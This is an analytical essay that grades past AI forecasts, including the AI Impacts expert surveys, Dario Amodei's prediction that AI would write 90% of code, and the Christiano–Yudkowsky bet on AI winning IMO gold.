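Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with almost identical questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, a 17% response rate. Most respondents were new.

This time Alexander found that nine tasks had arrived before their median forecast dates and none had arrived late or on time. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Some of the tasks had arrived before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but the median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. The median date was 2025 for both writing simple Python code and sorting unfamiliar images into groups, but Alexander dated both achievements to 2021.

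Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so concluded that the task was harder than it sounded. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that he and his fellow judges decided ChatGPT could do. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed. AI could not yet do these tasks when the experts answered, but the median forecasts still ranged from four to ten years.

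That is strong evidence against the experts if ChatGPT met the criteria, but a strict grader could dispute some of the five. They appear to include two tasks on answering factual questions. These required AI, "having found the answers on the internet", to do better than an expert with internet access, but ChatGPT could not search the internet at release. Some respondents may have forecast later dates because they had a higher standard in mind than Alexander's judges did.

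Alexander also compared the dates in the two surveys. In the six years between them, the expected date for the median task slipped by three years. If the experts had learned nothing new, the dates should have stayed the same. He related the slip to Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. Under a pure version of that law, every date would have slipped by six years, about twice as much as the median task did.

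This could explain why similar answers received such different grades. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task will look accurate if asked in 2016 about a task that AI achieves in 2022, but badly wrong if asked again a few months before AI achieves it.

But the experts brought other milestones forward. They moved theorem proving 29 years earlier, from 2066 to 2037, and the Putnam 24 years earlier, from 2051 to 2027. Their forecast for human-level AI barely moved. In 2016 they forecast it for 2061, 45 years away, and in 2022 they forecast it for 2059, 37 years away. If it had stayed 45 years away, the 2022 forecast would have been 2067.

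### What later surveys did with the tasks

The 2023 survey kept all 32 tasks, whether or not AI had achieved them. Grace and colleagues found that the expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. On average, it moved one year earlier even though about 14 months had passed, reversing the previous trend towards later dates.

The forecast for theorem proving hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. With both forms of the question combined, the 2023 respondents put it 22 years away, in about 2045. They also considered seven new tasks, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help, which they put 27 years away.

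AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". The *FAQ* also advised readers to treat such forecasts as rough estimates, since there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

Experts also expected too little progress in a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was a different group answering a different kind of question, so the result can't settle how good the 2016 forecasts were, but it is consistent with the 2022 results.

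### How the question changed the answer

In the 2016 survey, respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years. Others were asked for the chance within 40 years and gave a median of 30%, though consistent answers would have given about 50%. After adjusting for region, seniority and other differences between respondents, Grace and colleagues estimated that asking for a date instead of a probability had an effect equivalent to making the forecast dates about 29% sooner.

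The pattern is less regular for individual tasks. Levermore compared ten of them and found that the fixed-year form gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. One of the clearest differences was in forecasts for composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. Fixed-probability respondents gave it a 50% chance in ten years, while fixed-year respondents gave it 27.5%.

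The ten-year window closed in mid-2026, so a grader can now score both forms:

| Outcome by mid-2026 | Squared gap for 50% | Squared gap for 27.5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI could compose such a song | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| AI could not | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two groups of respondents came from the same population and considered the same task, but one group's score could be twice as bad as the other's, or three times as good.

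A separate change of wording had an even larger effect. The forecast of 2061 was for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and her colleagues asked about every *occupation*, the median was 2138. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 77-year gap therefore looks like an effect of wording. Gaps of more than 60 years appeared again in 2022 and 2023.

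Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. People asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have imagined employers actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Someone who grades "the experts' forecast" of human-level AI must first choose between two dates many decades apart.

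### Regrading five tasks in late 2026

The table adds the fixed-probability answers to 2016 and rounds half-years up:

| Task | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict on the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | AI has proved theorems of the required standard | Much too pessimistic, unless "routinely and autonomously" rules it out |
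| Putnam | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | A model has outscored the best human | Much too pessimistic |
| StarCraft | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | AlphaStar beat nearly everyone, but not clearly the very best | Too optimistic, unless feasibility is enough |
| Laundry | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 | Robots can fold clothes, but a match for human speed is harder to establish | Probably too optimistic |
| Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | No well-known victory over the best players | Too optimistic, unless feasibility is enough |

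**Theorem proving.** AI systems have now proved new theorems that top journals would publish, including solutions to well-known open problems. The survey's milestone also required a system to come up with such theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously". People have usually chosen the problems, so a strict grader could leave the forecast unresolved. Even so, the experts' median of 2066 looks decades too late. They gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2026, so reaching it this year would fall at the edge of their range.

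**The Putnam.** In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, in which the best human scored 90. The model did not take the contest alongside the students, and it used a lot of computing power, but the survey did not rule out either. The experts' median forecast was about 26 years too late. Their forecast for theorem proving was off by more years, but the Putnam forecast was worse because they gave the milestone less than a 10% chance of happening even by 2030.

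AlphaStar's 2019 results still seem to be the main evidence on the StarCraft milestone, and no widely reported match has settled whether a program can beat the champions from video alone. Levermore's verdict of "not met" therefore stands if the grader requires a demonstration, but if feasibility is enough, the experts' median forecast, 2021, could easily have been right.

**Laundry.** In October 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them. The survey's standard was to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A video can't establish that without a timed comparison. Alexander's table shortened the standard to folding as well as "the best humans", which is harder to meet, so a grader who worked from his summary could fail a robot that met the survey's standard.

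**Angry Birds.** Alexander listed the game as unbeaten in 2023, and no leading laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt since. AI has improved so much at harder problems that a determined laboratory could very likely win within a year. But that is weak evidence that one could have won by 2022, the year by which the experts were 90% sure AI could do it.

By mid-2026, the 90% dates had passed for nine of the 32 tasks, including StarCraft, laundry and Angry Birds. Well-calibrated forecasters should miss about one in nine. If a grader counts those three as misses and treats the tasks as independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have about a 5% chance of doing this badly or worse. If the grader accepts that all three were feasible, none of them counts as a miss.

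"Just right" was a defensible description of how many tasks AI had achieved by early 2023, but it poorly describes the forecasts for particular tasks as judged in late 2026. The experts were far too pessimistic about mathematics and, on the public evidence, too optimistic about robots and some games. Levermore had noticed part of this pattern in 2023, when text generation and coding were ahead of the experts' dates while games and robotics were behind. These errors can cancel out in a count of tasks, but they would have badly misled anyone who used the survey to plan for AI mathematicians or laundry robots.

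## AI-written code: "90 percent" in three to six months

The 2016 survey asked when AI would be able to write a simple sorting program. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast: AI would write 90% of the code within three to six months. The forecast is hard to grade, despite its specific number and close deadline, because Amodei did not explain which code he was counting. One grader gave it an F, Amodei called it "absolutely true", and others have reached several verdicts in between.

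### What Amodei said

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the moderator had asked whether AI would help people do more or leave them idle, and Amodei took programming as an example. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" in which AI writes "essentially all of the code".

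Amodei was much more confident about the 90% than about "essentially all". "We'll be there" is a forecast, even with "I think" in front of it, but "may be" commits him to very little. A grader could mark the twelve-month statement wrong only by showing that it was never a real possibility. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quotes the "may" correctly, but the caption under his photograph drops it and has AI writing all code by "this time next year".

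Amodei also said programmers would still have to decide what a program was for, make the main design decisions, fit their work in with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while they still did these things, although he thought it would eventually take over these "little islands" too. So he wasn't predicting that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs within six months.

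### Which code counts

"The code" most naturally means all the code that anyone writes, and Fore reported it as "all the code produced". But Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was extrapolating from his own company. A generous grader could therefore count only Anthropic's code, and an even more generous one could accept 90% on some of Anthropic's teams.

The grader also has to decide what to count as code. Programmers "merge" finished work by adding it to a shared codebase. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also write many short scripts that they run once and throw away. Some merged lines come from neither people nor AI, because ordinary software tools generate them.

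Suppose a company merges 100 lines of code, of which AI wrote 81, people wrote 9 and a non-AI tool generated 10. AI also wrote 100 lines of scripts that nobody kept.

| What the grader counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| All merged lines | 81 ÷ 100 = 81% |
| Merged lines that a person or an AI wrote | 81 ÷ 90 = 90% |
| All merged lines and the scripts | 181 ÷ 200 ≈ 91% |

The example is invented, but Anthropic's own figures have differed by about this much for the same reasons.

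### Verdicts from September 2025 to September 2026

The six-month window closed on 10 September 2025. A few days earlier, The Information, a technology news site, ran a column explaining why the prediction "hasn't panned out". Its reporters had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast as a claim about all code, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. The column wrongly said that more than six months had passed, though the few remaining days could not have changed the verdict.

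ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also read the forecast as industry-wide and found it far from coming true. It cited Google's figure of more than 25% and Microsoft's of 20% to 30%. Both figures were at least four months old when the window closed, but nobody had published anything suggesting that the industry had since reached 90%.

Amodei defended the forecast as a claim about Anthropic. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said "on many teams" but not uniformly.

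Both remarks appear in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt graded the forecast just over seven months after Amodei made it. Greenblatt drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. He thought AI's share of all code that was at all useful was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He considered merged lines the fairer measure, since that is roughly what people mean when they discuss how much code an engineer has written.

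In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), but a company spokesperson put the share between 70% and 90%. Cherny had not written any code himself for over two months, so he may have been generalizing from the people around him.

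At the twelve-month mark, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast. The blog's author had saved it a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. He now thought AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code, though he had no measurements to support this. He objected that Amodei had made the change sound too simple, because AI was also producing a lot of software that nobody would otherwise have written.

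Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports more precisely that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. A footnote explains that Anthropic's leaders had been saying "90% or more" because they were including scripts and experimental code. It also describes 80% as conservative, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. The Next Web's headline on the report, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, used the lower figure, while The Decoder used "over 90".

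The latest figures come from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a short AI-generated news item about an amended version, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), published the day after the first filing, gives the same percentage in its headline but applies it to Claude's own code.

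| Date | Months after the forecast | Which code | AI's share | Verdict on "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 | All code, according to The Information and ITPro | Roughly 20–40% | Failed |
| October 2025 | 7 | "Many teams" at Anthropic, according to Amodei | 90% | "Absolutely true" |
| October 2025 | 7 | Anthropic's merged lines, according to Greenblatt | About 50% | Wrong |
| January 2026 | 10 | Anthropic's code, by an unstated measure | 70–90% | Late, and possibly not there yet |
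| March 2026 | 12 | All new code, as guessed by Daring Fireball | Possibly 90% or more | Possibly right, but late |
| May 2026 | 14 | Anthropic's merged lines | Over 80% | Late, and probably not there yet |
| May 2026 | 14 | Anthropic's code, including scripts | 90% or more | Right by then, but nobody has published the date it was reached |
| September 2026 | 18 | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | Over 90% | Right, but about a year late |

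The case that Amodei's forecast came true on time is strongest if the count of AI-written code includes scripts. Greenblatt's guess for October suggests Anthropic could have been close to 90% by that count when the window closed, but the company has not published a figure for September 2025.

### Code outside Anthropic

The most careful study of the wider industry, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), has an awkward date for judging this forecast. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise functions (small units of a program) that AI had written in the programming language Python. For human examples, they mostly used functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write new code from the description. They then ran the classifier on 31 million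 functions from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code.

An earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors by December 2024. Its estimates for other countries ranged from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China. In the version *Science* published in 2026, the US estimate was 29%, and the abstract introduced it with the word "currently". Nolan likewise reported that about 29% of functions "are now AI-written". But the data end about three months before Amodei made his forecast, so they provide a baseline for it but can't show whether he was right. The study also covers only open-source Python, and companies may use AI more or less than open-source contributors do.

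The estimate for 2024 is surprisingly high next to Anthropic's report that Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits until Claude Code appeared in February 2025. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's engineers used AI a tenth as much as the average open-source contributor. More likely, they were copying code from a chatbot into their editors, where the company's tracking would have had trouble identifying it, while Daniotti and colleagues' classifier was built to detect signs of AI in the code itself. If so, the share rose more slowly than Anthropic's figures suggest.

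A newer measure comes from GitHub's annual report. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents opened more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change) on the site in September 2026, up from 17% in March. This measure can understate AI's share of the code, because a programmer can have an agent write a change and then open the pull request personally. It can also overstate AI's share of the code that people end up using, because maintainers may reject agents' pull requests.

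The growth in GitHub's traffic hints at a much higher share. Programmers save their work in bundles called commits, and Anthropic's report notes that GitHub received about one billion of them in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. If people without AI were still making no more than one billion of those, the rest would be due to AI or other automation:

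(14 − 1) ÷ 14 ≈ 93%

This rough calculation fits Daring Fireball's guess, but a commit can contain one line or thousands, and some of the new commits may come from automated accounts producing things that nobody uses. On the industry-wide reading, the forecast was clearly wrong in September 2025. A grader in late 2026 could defend either "still wrong" or "right, but late", depending on whether they count pull requests or commits.

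### Scoring the miss

Amodei gave no probability for his forecast, so Greenblatt had to infer one. He assumed that the forecast applied to Anthropic, and that "three to six months" was a range around Amodei's median date:

(3 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4.5 months

Someone with a median of 4.5 months must give the event more than a 50% chance of happening by six months. Greenblatt put it at around 65%. On that basis, the Brier score for the six-month deadline is:

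(0.65 − 0)² ≈ 0.42

That is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

Greenblatt measured the loss in bits, which compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave it twice the probability that a rival did wins by one bit, and one who gave it four times the probability wins by two. Greenblatt had expected Amodei to be wrong but hadn't written down a full forecast of his own. He guessed that he would have won a little over one bit. He was comparing whole distributions, but the six-month deadline alone gives a similar answer. Amodei's implied chance of falling short was 35%. If Greenblatt's was 80%, he wins by:

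log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

Even someone who had been certain that Amodei would miss could have won only about 1.5 bits. A loss of one bit is therefore a fairly mild verdict, and it depends on the assumption that Amodei was only 65% sure:

| Chance that Amodei gave to 90% within six months | Brier score | Loss to someone who gave it 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.42 | 1.2 bits |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.4 bits |
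| 80% | 0.64 | 2.0 bits |
| 90% | 0.81 | 3.0 bits |

Some evidence suggests that 65% is too low. Earlier in the same talk, Amodei said that "we will get to" far more powerful AI within a few years, then put his confidence in that at 70% or 80%. If he was equally confident when he said "we'll be there", he lost between 1.4 and 2 bits.

In October 2025, Greenblatt himself expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's code nine to 15 months after Amodei's talk, between December 2025 and June 2026. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was "more than 80%" in May 2026, 14 months after the talk, and its share of contributions was over 90% in September, after 18 months. If both figures use the same measure, Claude probably passed 90% between June and September, at the end of Greenblatt's range or up to about three months after it.

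Greenblatt may have done better on his own criteria. He wanted to count code that human employees wrote or might have written, which probably excludes the automatically generated lines. Without those lines, Claude's share of the code could have reached 90% by May. So he was either right or slightly too optimistic, which is a good result for a forecast based on incomplete inside information.

Amodei's implied median was 4.5 months, and the event took somewhere between 14 and 18:

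14 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 3.1  
18 ÷ 4.5 = 4

Amodei was therefore too early by a factor of three or four, slightly more than Hinton's own estimate of three for his radiology forecast. But Amodei's window was so short that he missed its end by only eight to 12 months.

### Lines of code and finished software

AI's share of the code can rise because people write less or because AI writes more. Daring Fireball's author suggested that AI might be generating ten times as much code as people write, even if people were writing about as much as before. The share would then be:

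10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

AI would have passed 90% without replacing a single line that a person would have written.

Something like this has happened at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the tracking credited Claude with about 80% of it. The uncredited lines therefore came to:

8 × 20% = 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024

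金融界 reports that in the third quarter the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The 10% of that code that is uncredited would alone be about 4.5 times the 2024 output. Engineers are surely not typing more than four times as much as before, especially as some of them no longer write any code. Most of the uncredited lines were probably written by Claude or generated automatically, so AI would have written well over 90% of the code written by either AI or people. But the increase from eight times to 45 times in a single quarter is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

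Whatever the exact figure, merging 45 times as much code doesn't mean an engineer is doing 45 times as much useful work. Anthropic calls even the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of the code, and a reader of his post replied that anything under four times would be a surprise. The poll result is closer to the reader's view, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

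The best evidence on finished software comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had started using AI coding tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 so many people were using AI privately that non-users were hard to identify. They then compared output at each stage, from writing lines of code to releasing a new version of a program. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone), the increases were:

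| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If these developers still wrote as many lines themselves as before, AI's share of their code would be:

(17.3 − 1) ÷ 17.3 ≈ 94%

By Amodei's measure they would have passed 90%, yet they released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the company produces more code.

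Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces. Developers were releasing more new apps overall, but people weren't using new apps any more than before in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study measures quality only indirectly, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes much of Anthropic's code. Some of that code is clearly valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

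Productivity has become difficult to measure directly. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to repeat an experiment in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The earlier experiment had found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than before, but it considers the new results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who refused were probably among the people it helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

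By autumn 2026, Anthropic was proposing a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Campbell (2026) reports the result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic published this figure in the same month that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase. Both figures come from the company, and the gap between them shows how much of AI development lies outside writing code, including choosing which experiments to run.

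METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's overall pace using internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Doubling that pace is a major change, but nobody could have predicted it from a 90% share of the code or a 45-fold increase in output.

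### How much credit Amodei deserves

Amodei missed his deadline on both the natural reading of his forecast and Greenblatt's more generous one. But he was right that the change would be very large and fast. Greenblatt's estimate and Anthropic's later figures put Claude's share of the company's merged code at about 50% after seven months and over 80% after 14. Even if the tracking missed a lot of copied code at the start, few people in March 2025 expected this.

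Fore quotes a rival forecast from the same week by Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, who thought that AI could write "more like 20-30% of the code" and explicitly rejected 90%. Krishna gave no date. If he meant the next six months across the industry, he was much closer than Amodei, since most estimates in September 2025 were in or near his range. If he meant that AI would level off there, he was probably wrong within 18 months. By then, agents were starting more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub and writing over 90% of the code at one leading company, so the longer window favors Amodei.

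Amodei also correctly predicted that programmers would specify and design while AI wrote the code. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct Claude and review its work. He had a fair complaint about critics who pointed to the engineers he hadn't fired, because those critics were judging a forecast about code by the number of jobs, as people did with Hinton's forecast about radiology.

The strongest criticism of Amodei is that he kept loosening the criteria after making the forecast. In March he spoke of "the code", by September he was defending a claim about Anthropic's code, and in October he reduced it to "many teams" only when Benioff questioned him. Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's later "absolutely true" than by the original mistake, because journalists repeated it and Amodei did not clearly correct it. Anthropic sells coding tools, so Amodei had a commercial reason to make the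 forecast look successful. The company could have prevented much of the confusion by publishing the share of its merged lines written by AI in 2025. Greenblatt asked for an official figure with a precise definition, and Anthropic published something close to that the following year.

Greenblatt also worried that criticism like his would discourage company leaders from making specific short-term forecasts, which he thinks are valuable because outsiders can check them within months. Nolan reports that Amodei made another such forecast in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing "most or all" of software engineering from start to finish. The window closes in January 2027, so it is too early to mark this forecast wrong. A grader will again have to decide whether he meant Anthropic or everyone, and how much weight to put on "might".

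## Mathematics: a settled bet and forecasts graded early

Amodei made his forecast about code without agreeing with anyone on how to grade it. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, took more care when they disagreed about how soon AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), publishing their probabilities in advance. Christiano conceded after the 2025 contest, but he had already noticed that he and Yudkowsky might not have been predicting the same event.

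The IMO is a yearly contest for people under 20 who have not started university. Contestants sit two papers, each lasting four and a half hours and containing three seven-point problems, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top tenth win gold.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast

The argument began in November 2021. A few months later, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would win gold (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, 2022). He gave a 4% chance that such an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 unless the topics of problems 3 and 6 fell into certain patterns. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule.

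Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) at 16% or more. He noticed that the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest to build a gold-medal AI, required developers to release their system as open source before the olympiad began. He called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his 16% was for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

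Christiano had borrowed most of his terms from the Grand Challenge, including the requirement that the AI exist before the contest. So he was forecasting a result at an olympiad, while Yudkowsky was forecasting that a capability would exist by December. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would settle the bet:

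- A company had to announce credibly that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. It could grade the answers itself if its verdict looked defensible.
- Only complete solutions counted, and the AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- The developers couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one.
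- If they made the attempt within a week of the olympiad, Christiano would assume that they had followed these rules unless there were clear signs that they hadn't.

Christiano said he would have raised his forecast to 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, but he thought it was "not crazy".

The difference matters because the problems and their solutions appear online straight after the contest. One trader on Manifold expected that models would certainly be able to solve the 2025 problems by December, because they would have trained on them. Two others disagreed over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper. One said it could, if its developers confirmed that it had never seen those problems. The other thought this clearly broke the rule that the AI must exist before the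 contest, and bet heavily against. Christiano then told Manifold users that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

### The July 2025 results

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, the cutoff for gold that year. Both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth.

IMO coordinators officially graded DeepMind's result. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the coordinators used the same criteria as for students and that the IMO's president confirmed the score. The model worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about olympiad mathematics. The coordinators checked only the answers, so they could not confirm how the system had produced them.

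OpenAI arranged its own grading by three former IMO medalists, according to Jiang (2025) in *openai claiming gold medal results*, a discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean. It announced its score two days before DeepMind, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes both companies on the timing. Demis Hassabis said DeepMind had waited because the IMO's board originally asked laboratories to let independent experts verify the results first. OpenAI's Noam Brown said a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.

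This dispute didn't affect the bet, since Christiano had already said he would accept a company's own grading. It would have mattered for a question that required official certification, because only DeepMind's entry would have counted.

| Event | Who forecast it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An open-source AI, released before the contest, wins gold | Nobody, but the Grand Challenge required it | Neither entry qualified |
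| An AI built before the contest wins gold within the time limit | Christiano, 8% | Happened |
| The capability exists by the end of 2025 | Yudkowsky, at least 16% | Happened |
| An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem | Christiano, 4% | Did not happen |

Yudkowsky therefore won on either version of the gold forecast, but the size of his win depends on which of Christiano's figures a grader uses. Early in the argument, before he had looked at any olympiad problems, Christiano had put the chance by the end of 2025 below 4%. Measured in bits, as Greenblatt did for Amodei, and taking Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, the results are:

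Christiano at 4%: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.04) = 2 bits  
Christiano at 8%: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit  
Christiano at 10%: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.7 bits

Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning the medal, which is too low to count as predicting it. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

Christiano's reasoning was better than his probability. He had worried mainly that a conventional theorem-proving program might win gold in a year when four solved problems were enough. That nearly happened in 2024, when two specialized DeepMind systems solved four problems and scored 28, one point below gold. They also needed two to three days and human help translating the problems, so they would have failed his other conditions. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the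 mathematics of counting and arranging things. In 2025 a language model won gold, but the problem it failed to solve was a hard one in combinatorics.

The gold medal settled the bet, but it was a weak measure of how much AI had improved that summer, partly because of the year's mix of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals required only the ability to solve easy and medium problems, which AI had already shown. In May, Google had announced that the same kind of Gemini model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. The sixth IMO problem was so hard that AI's failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

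### What the markets were pricing

Manifold's market on the bet stood at 45% at one point and later resolved to "yes" because Christiano acknowledged the result. Its rules required only that *either* man concede that AI had succeeded. The trader who worried about training on the problems also complained that this rule biased the market towards "yes".

A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest, regardless of what either man said, and gave the AI the same time limits as humans. At one point before the contest, its price was 69%. Traders commenting on Manifold noticed that real-money markets were at about 30%, and one suggested that those markets probably required an open-source AI. If so, the condition Yudkowsky had dismissed as a silly obstacle could explain much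 of the gap. The July results met the second market's terms, but a market requiring an open-source AI would have had to resolve to "no" on the same evidence.

### What the 2022 tournament shows about its forecasters

Christiano's 8% was close to what other specialists thought. From June to October 2022, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many topics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened:

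| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the olympiad alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. The experts score better by about 1.9 bits, although they too were more than 90% sure AI would not win gold in time.

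One event can't show that either group was badly calibrated. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and the olympiad could have been that one. The other three results make this explanation less convincing, since both groups underestimated AI every time. But the four results are not independent, because better language models helped with all of them.

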